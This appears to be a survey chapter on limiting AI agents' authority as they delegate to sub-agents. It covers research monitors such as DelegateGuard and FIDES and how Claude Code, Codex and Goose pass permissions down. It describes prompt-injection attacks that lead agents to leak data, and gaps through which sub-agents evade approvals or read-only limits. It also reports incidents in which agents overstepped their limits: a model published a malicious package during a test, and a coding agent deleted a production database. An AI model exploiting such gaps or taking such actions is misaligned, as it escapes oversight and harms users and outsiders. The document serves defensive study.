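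The comparison is not quite fair to Progent, however. A model generated Progent's policies from the user's request and the list of tools. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand after reading the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, though they fixed the policies before the tests began. Some of AgentCap's advantage therefore comes from human work that a company would have to repeat for its own tools.

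### The work of writing policies

None of these studies measures how long that work takes. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates covered all 70 contracts in one set of PORTICO tasks, which suggests that authors can reuse much of what they write. He did not record the time spent on writing or review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

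Policy mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. In AgentCap's customer service policy, one rule required an agent to hold a permit before it could delete a customer's record, and another barred it from holding both the permit and permission to delete, so no agent could have deleted a record. AgentCap's analyser found the conflict before deployment, and a similar fault in the banking policy was then corrected.

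Policies that grant too much authority cause no error message. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately put the wrong file in a PORTICO contract, the monitor enforced the contract with the error in it. Having users write the policies does not seem to solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies written by the participants blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

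### Delay

The checks take almost no time. AgentCap took a median of 67 microseconds to issue a permit and 80 to verify it, so 20 tool calls would add about 3 milliseconds. Verifying a chain of three delegations took 151 microseconds. A check at commit time, as in CommitGate, is also quick.

Most of the delay comes from the steps around a check. PORTICO's agent can't use a new grant until its next turn, which requires another call to the model. Retries after a refusal also take time, as they did under CapScope. If a grant needs a person's approval, the task may wait until that person responds.

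## Which harms narrowing prevents and which it does not

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tests a reference monitor that narrows authority at every delegation. The monitor stopped most of the attacks tested, and the paper proves that the rest would get past any monitor of the same kind.

In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract, and the agent hands the formatting to a worker. Someone has planted an instruction in the contract to first send all the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. A misled worker could obey, create another agent with wider access than its own, or keep acting after the user has cancelled the task.

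### DelegateGuard's grants

Each agent acts under a grant with seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

| Part | Meaning | In the formatting worker's grant |
|---|---|---|
| h | the agent that holds the grant | the worker |
| p | purpose | formatting, as part of summarising the contract |
| L | labels of the data it may handle | confidential contract clauses |
| O | operations it may perform | transform, transmit |
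| S | sinks it may use | the reply to the user |
| d | levels of delegation left | fewer than its parent has |
| r | whether the grant has ended early | no |

A sink is any place an agent can send data, such as an email address, a web address or a shared memory. The monitor allows an action only if the agent holds the grant, the purpose fits, and the operation, labels and sink are all on the lists. Every grant further up the chain must also still be active.

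An agent with grant Gₚ can create a child grant G_c only if

p_c ≼ pₚ, L_c ⊆ Lₚ, O_c ⊆ Oₚ, S_c ⊆ Sₚ and d_c < dₚ

where ≼ means the same purpose or a part of it. If the main agent tried to add the outside web address to the worker's sinks, the monitor would reject the grant before the worker had read anything. This is the narrowing rule applied to several lists at once, and the same induction shows that every action stays within the user's original grant.

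Revoking a grant also revokes every grant below it. Many agent frameworks queue work, so a worker may start after the user has cancelled the whole task. That worker would fail the check even if its own grant looked valid, because a grant above it had ended.

### Forty-five attacks

The benchmark has five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling a meeting, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating a customer record. The attacker's text arrives in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The attacker tries to get the worker to send data outside, create a more powerful agent or act after a cancellation. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 attacks. Each has a harmless control in which the worker sends data where the task requires, so a monitor that refused everything would fail the controls.

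With scripted agents, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 controls. This shows only that the code enforces its rules, because every scripted attack attempted an action outside the grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues then let two small open models choose the actions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked every one. Stronger models would probably propose fewer such actions, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on the model.

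In a further study of 90 runs, half of them attacked, Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages over several turns and could revise a plan after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 (84.4%) to nine (20%), and all 45 harmless runs finished with it in place. The model did not always revise its plan after a refusal. In one email task, it tried the same forbidden transmission again, and the monitor blocked it again.

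All nine leaks came from code review, where the attack worked in every attacked run. It never worked in the other four tasks, which also had nine attacked runs each. The leak rate of 0.20 therefore reflects a single task in which the monitor gave no protection against leaks, not a one-in-five chance of failure in each task. The reviewing agent handles details of a vulnerability that is still under embargo, and its job is to post a comment that outsiders can read, so an attacker who wants those details doesn't need a new sink.

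### Four other treatments

Tran-Truong and colleagues also wrote 26 attacks for an adversary who knows the rules, most of which stay within the granted authority. They compared DelegateGuard with four baselines. One had no control. A static allowlist named the sinks each task could use. A simple label tracker checked which data could go to which sink, without considering who sent it. An output monitor blocked any message containing a marker planted in the secret. The last two columns come from runs of complete tasks.

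| Treatment | Leaks in 26 attacks | Harmless actions blocked, of 5 | Leak rate in complete tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 18 | 0 | 73% | 100% |
| Static allowlist | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Label tracker | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

DelegateGuard did no better at preventing leaks than a plain allowlist of permitted sinks. The allowlist was already narrow, because each task has only one legitimate sink. This makes the benchmark a weak test of setting different limits for different agents, which seemed to account for most of CapScope's success.

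DelegateGuard stopped ten other cases that the allowlist let through. In five, a worker tried to finish a job after its task had been cancelled, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted sink. A list of sinks cannot rule out these harms, because the sink itself is acceptable in every case.

The results also depend on the first grant in the chain, which trusted software called the adapter writes from the user's request. Adding one outside web address to this grant for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. The other 15, which involved cancelled tasks, still failed. Leaving a needed operation out of the grant blocked every harmless control.

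### Why a permitted public sink defeats the monitor

Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises the code-review leaks to any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, and ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. If such a monitor permits a sink that the attacker can observe, then for any secret, the monitor allows some run that delivers it through that sink.

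The proof treats the monitor's decision as a function M(h, p, o, L, s, c), where o is the operation, s the sink and c the chain of grants. The message text is not an input. Because s is a permitted sink, M allows some harmless message to it. If the secret replaces the text of that message and nothing else changes, M receives the same inputs and returns the same decision, so the attacker reads the secret at s.

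The assumption that the labels stay the same deserves scrutiny. They can stay the same in DelegateGuard, because a grant lists labels and sinks separately. An agent allowed to handle vulnerability details and to post public comments is therefore allowed to post the details. In some of the tests, the worker also declared its own labels and could leave one out, although the design calls for trusted software to attach them.

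A stricter grant could pair labels with sinks to keep embargoed data out of public comments. But the reviewer writes its comment after reading the embargoed details, so a cautious system would have to label the comment as embargoed too, and the reviewer couldn't post anything. Allowing safe comments would require something to examine their content.

Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that such sinks need a second control. This can be declassification, in which a trusted step approves particular data for release, or a monitor that reads what agents send. Reading everything is a poor solution. Their output monitor blocked four of the five harmless controls because a user's own contract summary also contains confidential text.

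Checking content only at sinks that outsiders can see would be more sensible. In this benchmark, it would apparently have stopped the code-review leaks without blocking any harmless task, since the output of all four blocked controls went to the user or to internal records. The researchers leave this combination to future work. Detecting leaks would be harder in practice, because a real filter could not rely on a planted marker and an agent might paraphrase the vulnerability or reveal it over several comments.

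The same reasoning applies to misuse that leaks nothing. Suppose two of the shop's customers each ask for a £60 refund for a kettle they say never arrived, and one of them is lying. The agent, purpose, tool and amount are the same for both, so a monitor that checks only those must allow both refunds or neither. The boundary keeps the loss small, but only outside evidence, such as the courier's delivery record, can distinguish the honest claim from the false one.

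### Harm through a callee's reply

The shop's complaints agent cannot send email, but its reply might still lead the coordinating agent to send one without either agent exceeding its boundary. Narrowing the coordinating agent's boundary would help prevent this, but narrowing the complaints agent's boundary further would not.

Peters-Gill and colleagues staged an attack of this kind. A user asked an orchestrating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent returned this instruction with the records, and the orchestrator included the resulting summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the planted instruction as part of its task and sent both the Slack message and the email.

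All three agents were running CaMeL, and the plans of the database agent and the orchestrator did not change. A grant that allowed only Julie's Slack account as a sink would have blocked the email, but not an instruction to tell Julie something false.

### Rights that stay cut after a call

Java's search of the call stack has the same weakness, because it forgets a function as soon as that function returns. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, proposed a rule that remembers. Each piece of code has fixed rights, which usually depend on where it came from. If the pieces that have run so far have the rights R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, and the program started with C₀, its current rights are

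Cₙ = C₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Unlike the formula for a chain of nested calls, this one also includes code that has already finished. Banerjee and Naumann say the effect protects both sides of a call, because a program's rights after running some code are at most its rights before.

In one of Abadi and Fournet's examples, a trusted program asks a plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete. The plug-in returns the name of the password file, and the program deletes that file.

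| Step | Rights under stack search | Rights under the history rule |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts | all | all |
| The plug-in runs | no file access | no file access |
| The plug-in returns a name | all | no file access |
| The program tries to delete the file | succeeds | fails |

The history rule also works when a compiler discards a function's stack frame early, because the system stores the current rights in an ordinary variable. Likewise, in a handoff between agents, the first agent's limit would still apply after that agent had left the conversation.

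Under this rule, a caller loses every right that any code it has called lacks. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann object that the rule is safe but may prevent authorised code from running. In the shop with ten specialists, a coordinating agent that started with all thirty rights would have three left after calling one specialist and none after calling a second, because no two specialists share a right.

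Abadi and Fournet therefore include two ways to restore rights. Grant raises them temporarily for one block of code, much as Java's doPrivileged does. With Accept, a caller that has just used less trusted code checks the result, takes responsibility for it and regains some or all of its earlier rights. If that code ends with an unhandled error, the rights stay reduced.

Accept works well when the result is easy to check. A program can confirm that a file name lies in the temporary folder, or that a number is positive. A check for a paragraph of English that may contain an instruction is much harder to write, and a coordinating agent that accepted every reply would be no better protected than before.

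Abadi and Fournet did not fully implement the rule in a working system, so they had no measurements of how often ordinary programs would fail. They also describe the rule as an approximation, because it records which code has run but not where data went. An agent can read a hostile email through a trustworthy mail tool, and the history will still contain only trusted code.

### Labels that follow the data

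Information-flow tracking, which ELBA also uses, attaches the restriction to the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each item a label that records whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. If an agent combines two items with readers R₁ and R₂ and levels of trust t₁ and t₂, the result has the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

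For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Carl may read one note, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another. A summary of both notes can go only to Ben and Carl. If either note is untrusted, so is the summary. A model's answer may depend on anything in its conversation, so the answer receives the combined label of the whole conversation. The runtime then allows an important action, such as a payment, only if the conversation is still trusted.

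This would stop the complaints agent's reply from triggering an email, because the reply depends on a stranger's text and so carries an untrusted label. But it would also stop the coordinating agent from paying any refund after reading a customer's complaint. As in the history rule, each new item can only lower the label, and the shop's work is mostly reading untrusted text and acting on it.

Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Switching on the policies reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

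| Tasks | No policies | Basic label tracking | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Basic tracking caused no loss on travel tasks, because the policies let many of their tools run in an untrusted conversation as long as no private data went to the wrong reader. FIDES, the researchers' own system, recovers part of the loss on other tasks by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planning model can pass on a hidden result without reading it, as in ELBA, and a separate model without tools can process it, as in CaMeL.

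FIDES controls where data goes, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Preventing this would come close to banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agent conversations, prevents a smaller leak by letting a program that tests an item's label learn only whether the label falls within a fixed limit.

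### Fewer approvals, more tokens

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that completion rates like these make label tracking look worse than it is. Many real products ask a person before every important action, and a fair comparison should count those requests. With labels, the agent needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. Their own system, Prudentia, also tells the planning model about the policies, so that it can avoid breaking them. These are the results for GPT-5 on AgentDojo:

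| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every important action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic label tracking | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed more tasks without help than the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. One reason is that Prudentia can ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user endorses the email without noticing a planted eleventh job, they have approved that job too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user judges correctly.

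Prudentia also uses more tokens than basic label tracking. With GPT-4o, it cost about four to ten times as much per task, although the most expensive set of tasks averaged only about six cents per task. The researchers had not yet tried to reduce this cost. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also names running costs as an obstacle and calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe.

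### Replies with a fixed shape

A caller can keep its own label from falling if another agent does the reading and sends back very little. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts public bug reports. A program passes each page to a fresh sub-agent with an empty grant, asks whether the report describes a fault in one component, and reduces the reply to one of three fixed words. A hostile page can take over the sub-agent, but it can only change which word comes back. The protection disappears if the main agent also opens the page.

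*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent start such a reader whenever it needs one. The parent agent sets the format of the answer before the reader sees any untrusted text. It may allow a yes or no, a number within a range or a choice from a list, but not free text. The reader's label falls as it works, but the parent's label does not change, provided the system's owner has decided to trust answers in that format.

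On 20 multi-step office tasks, each repeated ten times, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% under APPA, 56.5% without separate readers, and 35.0% when APPA refused actions without listing ways to resolve the problem. No attack succeeded in any version. Much of the usefulness lost to label tracking therefore seems recoverable, at least on tasks where a short, structured answer is enough.

A misled reader can still choose a false answer from the permitted list. The shop could have a reader return an order number and one of three reasons for each complaint: never arrived, arrived broken or other. An instruction planted in a complaint to email the customer list would go no further than the reader. But planted text could make the reader return "never arrived" for a kettle the customer already has, and the coordinating agent might then pay a £60 refund that every boundary allows.

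## Whether deployed agent products follow the rule

DelegateGuard, a research prototype, applies the narrowing rule at every delegation. Deployed agent products mostly copy a parent's settings to its sub-agents instead. Copying keeps a sub-agent within its parent's limits, but the products allow exceptions. Some give a sub-agent a power its parent lacks, and others cancel a setting meant to make the sub-agent stricter.

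### What Claude Code and Codex pass down

Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, let a developer define a sub-agent in a short configuration file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the rules for Claude Code as of 23 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Subagents* gives those for Codex as of 17 June 2026. In the table, the approval mode determines which actions an agent may take without asking a person. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools, often from an outside service.

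| What the sub-agent gets | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | the main conversation's, except a few that sub-agents may not use; the file can remove more | the parent's MCP servers and skills, unless the file sets others |
| Approval mode | the parent's, or in some cases the one in the file | the parent's, including changes the user made during the session |
| Sandbox | the same working folder, or a separate copy of the project | the parent's, though the file can set another |
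| Credentials | a shared MCP server keeps the parent's connection; one defined in the file opens its own | OpenAI does not describe them |
| Nesting by default | three layers below the main conversation | one layer |

In both products, a sub-agent can have tools that its parent lacks, because the sub-agent's file can connect it to its own MCP server. Anthropic presents this as a feature, since the main conversation doesn't have to hold descriptions of tools it never uses. In the shop, the complaints agent could have the only connection to the payment account, as supporters of specialist agents recommend. Under strict narrowing, its refunds would fail because the coordinating agent would lack that connection.

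Approval modes depart from the rule less obviously. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the program asks a person for permission. In accept-edits mode, it edits files in the working folder without asking. Bypass mode skips permission prompts, with a few exceptions, and plan mode is for reading only. The mode a sub-agent runs in depends on both its parent's mode and its own file:

| Parent's mode | Mode in the sub-agent's file | Mode it runs in | Mode under strict narrowing |
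|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | accept edits | accept edits | Manual |
| accept edits | Manual | accept edits | Manual |
| bypass | plan | bypass | plan |
| plan | accept edits | plan | plan |
| Manual | bypass | Manual | Manual |

Let B be the effects the parent may commit without asking, and D those the sub-agent's own setting would allow. Strict narrowing always gives the sub-agent B ∩ D. In the first row, Claude Code gives it D, so it can edit files without a prompt even though its parent cannot. In the second and third rows, Claude Code gives it B, so a sub-agent meant to be read-only can change files if it has the tools to do so. A developer who wants a read-only sub-agent should therefore remove its write tools rather than rely on its mode. Claude Code has blocked the combination in the last row only since version 2.1.267.

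Codex has a similar gap. When it starts a child agent, it reapplies the sandbox and approval choices the user made during the session, even if the child's file has different defaults. A reviewer whose file marks it as read-only would apparently lose that limit if the user had chosen the permissive --yolo option. If the user chose read-only during the session, the child stays read-only. But if the parent's limit comes from a configuration file, OpenAI's rules do not clearly prevent a child from having a wider sandbox.

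One of Codex's rules is safer. If a child needs a new approval and nobody is there to give it, the action fails and the parent receives the error.

### Where Claude Code's limits leak

Claude Code's limits are looser at the second level of nesting. A developer can limit which kinds of sub-agent the main agent starts, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's own file. A sub-agent that may start others can therefore start any available kind, including a general-purpose agent with nearly every tool. Anthropic advises developers to withhold the tool for starting agents from a reviewer that should stay read-only, which implies that the reviewer could otherwise get a more powerful agent to make changes for it, much as the ticket-sorting agent did in ServiceNow's software.

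Giving a Claude Code sub-agent persistent memory also widens its rights. Claude Code automatically enables the tools for reading, writing and editing files so that the sub-agent can maintain its notes, even if the sub-agent's author listed only reading tools.

Approvals can also spread upwards. A background sub-agent sends its permission requests to the user. If the user approves one for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that approval to the whole session, including the main conversation, even though the user may have been thinking only of the sub-agent's task.

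Some limits do hold at every level. If an administrator's settings forbid a command such as "git push", the ban covers the main conversation and all its sub-agents. The same is true of hooks, scripts that Claude Code can run before each tool call and that can block the call. These limits work like the fixed outer limit L that defenders of narrowing accept for temporary grants. They apply equally to a caller and its callee, and neither can cross them.

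Claude Code also treats sub-agents differently depending on where their files come from. For security reasons, it ignores any approval mode, hooks or MCP servers defined in a plugin's agent files. It connects to MCP servers defined in a project's own agent files only after the user marks the project folder as trusted.

This protects users from strangers' files but less well from a misled agent. Anthropic suggests having Claude write the files, and a running session usually picks up a changed file within seconds. Letting the agent write them would be safe if files could only narrow authority, but in Claude Code a file can add rights, so someone has to read what the agent wrote. Anthropic's instructions include that check.

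### A Goose sub-agent that skipped its parent's approvals

Goose, an open-source agent, avoids the question of how to pass an approval mode on to sub-agents. According to Goose's *Subagents*, as of July 2026, it uses sub-agents only in its default autonomous mode and disables them in chat-only mode and in the two modes that ask for approval. Goose explained in April 2026 that, in those two modes, the program asks only about tools it classifies as writing tools.

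A Goose bug report, issue 11778, describes different behaviour. According to Tan and colleagues, a parent session that required approval for sensitive tools delegated work to a sub-agent, which started in automatic mode and ran tool calls without sending any request to the parent's user. A Goose maintainer acknowledged the report. It concerns one revision of the code, so it may not contradict the July documentation.

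This failure broke the central part of the rule, that the callee's boundary must lie within its caller's. Goose gave the sub-agent a fresh setting instead of deriving one from the parent. That setting allowed every call the sub-agent made, so a check on the sub-agent alone would have found nothing wrong.

Docker documented a design in August 2026 that should prevent this error. In its agent software, an agent's own safety setting can affect only a new root session. Sub-agents and agents that take over a conversation inherit the mode of the session that started them. The limit therefore still applies after a handoff, when Java's search of the call stack would no longer find it.

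Inheritance is harder when the sub-agent is a separate product. An example configuration that Goose published in November 2025 runs Codex, another company's program, as a sub-agent. Codex has its own OpenAI key and its own settings file, which turns off approval requests. Goose controls whether Codex is called, but Codex's settings limit what it can do after that.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires approval before its coding agent starts a sub-agent, as it does before the agent deletes files or runs shell commands (*Approval modes*, July 2026). Users can switch to an automatic mode, but only in sessions without a sandbox, and LangChain warns that this mode is a heuristic and does not contain the agent.

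### A read-only review that saved a file

The Codex case in Tan and colleagues is less clear. A user had a sub-agent do a read-only review of some code changes. The sub-agent called an image-generation tool, which saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The repository did not change, so someone who checked only its files would have concluded that the review was read-only. The user who filed issue 21827 suspected prompt injection or a corrupted tool call, while a Codex contributor classed the incident as model behaviour.

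This account gives no evidence that the sub-agent exceeded its parent's authority, since the parent may well have had the image tool too. The limit that failed was the sub-agent's own, the D in B ∩ D. If "read-only" was just a phrase in the prompt, the runtime had no such limit to enforce and the model did not follow its instructions, which would fit the contributor's view.

If the sandbox was also set to read-only, the fault is more serious, because the image tool must have reached the disk by a route the sandbox did not check. The proofs for ETAS assume complete mediation, which rules out such routes.

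Codex's design makes the second explanation possible in principle. OpenAI's *Codex* (March 2026) describes a sandbox that the operating system enforces on the user's computer. It usually confines the agent to the current workspace and blocks network access by default. Tools that connect to outside apps need a different control. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026), Codex always asks for approval before an app or MCP tool call if the tool is labeled destructive, which depends on the tool's developer labeling it accurately.

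Claude's workflows, which start many sub-agents for one job, also failed to apply the sub-agents' own limit. The documentation said these sub-agents would always run in accept-edits mode, whatever the user's session allowed. *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that they took on the session's approval mode instead. The sub-agents stayed within the session's limits, so the callee did not exceed its caller, but a user who had loosened the session and relied on the documentation would have had less protection than expected.

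### What 21 products use to enforce their limits

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. It draws on official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports, so it may miss controls that companies do not describe. Two researchers independently classified a random 20% of the papers and products and reconciled their categories. One then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the results.

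Sixteen of the 21 products let people set boundaries on tools, files, networks or similar resources. Fifteen ask for approval during a task, and 14 accept written policies. Wang and colleagues rank the ways of enforcing a boundary by how hard they are to bypass, from easiest to hardest:

| What enforces the boundary | Examples | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The application | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | a bug in the application or a prompt injection |
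| An agent framework | LangChain, CrewAI | somewhat harder to bypass than an application check |
| The operating system | sandboxes in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI | a flaw in the operating system |
| A virtual machine or container | Manus, Devin | an escape from the container |
| A cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock | the hardest to bypass |

The ranking is a judgement, because the researchers did not attack the products. Many products combine two or three of these layers. Written policies are often weaker, because five of the 14 rely on the model to obey a text, such as the project instructions that Claude Code reads, and a planted instruction can contradict that text.

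The survey describes the kinds of limits in three other products but did not examine what sub-agents inherit. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has rules that can depend on the values in a tool call, and it can run in an operating-system sandbox. OpenClaw keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each agent and can confine agents in containers. Its lists resemble the design in which specialists have their own rights, though the survey does not establish whether a calling agent's list also restricts the agents it calls. Microsoft's Agent Framework sets limits by tool and role and enforces them in the framework.

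OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for developers, not a finished agent. According to a comparison by Tan and colleagues, it provides tools, guardrails, logs and ways to involve a person, but no built-in limit on the effects a component may have. Developers therefore have to write any rule that limits a callee to what its caller may do. The comparison lists LangGraph, AutoGen and Strands in the same row as the Agents SDK.

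Wang and colleagues also found that, in the most common arrangement, users can widen a boundary during a session but not narrow it again. Each click on "always allow" in Claude Code widens the boundary, as does each approved expansion in Gemini CLI. In the main text, they report a way to narrow a boundary only in OpenClaw and in Cursor's administrator settings, but they add in an appendix that users can edit Claude Code's settings.

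Accumulated approvals undermine inheritance even where it works correctly. A sub-agent that copies its parent's rights at the end of a long session gets everything the user has approved since the start, even for finished tasks. The last sub-agent may therefore have far more authority than the first, although none exceeds its caller. PORTICO's grants end when a subtask does, but Wang and colleagues found no product that even shows users how far their approvals have widened a session's authority. Sandboxes reduce the need for these approvals. Wang and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

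None of the 21 products lets users label data by how far they trust it, the approach that FIDES uses against misleading replies. Claude Code has a much weaker substitute, which depends on the main model heeding a warning. As of November 2026, Anthropic adds a header to each sub-agent's report to inform the main model that instructions or claims of approval in the report do not carry the user's authority.

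### Tests with an open door to the internet

A product that follows the narrowing rule could still cause harm if its first boundary is too wide. Anthropic described such a boundary on 9 September 2026, in an account of its cybersecurity tests. As Tan and colleagues summarise one case, Claude Mythos 5 was told it was in an offline simulation, but a configuration error had given it access to the public internet. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, which affected people outside the test.

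The testers intended the root boundary B₀ to exclude the internet, but the computers enforced one that included it. If the model had passed the upload to a sub-agent under strict narrowing, the runtime would have allowed the upload because the parent could publish a package. The proof that no call exceeds B₀ still holds, but it doesn't protect against anything B₀ allows. DelegateGuard had the same weakness when its first grant was too wide.

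A stricter limit on a sub-agent could have stopped its own upload, but people who believed the test was offline had little reason to write one. Telling the model it was offline did not help either, because describing a boundary in a prompt does not enforce it.

The problem also occurs outside tests. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that let the agent write to production systems during development work. Both cases lacked an ordinary safeguard. Before the agent starts, someone can try a forbidden action from inside its environment, such as opening an outside web page or writing to the production database, and confirm that it fails.
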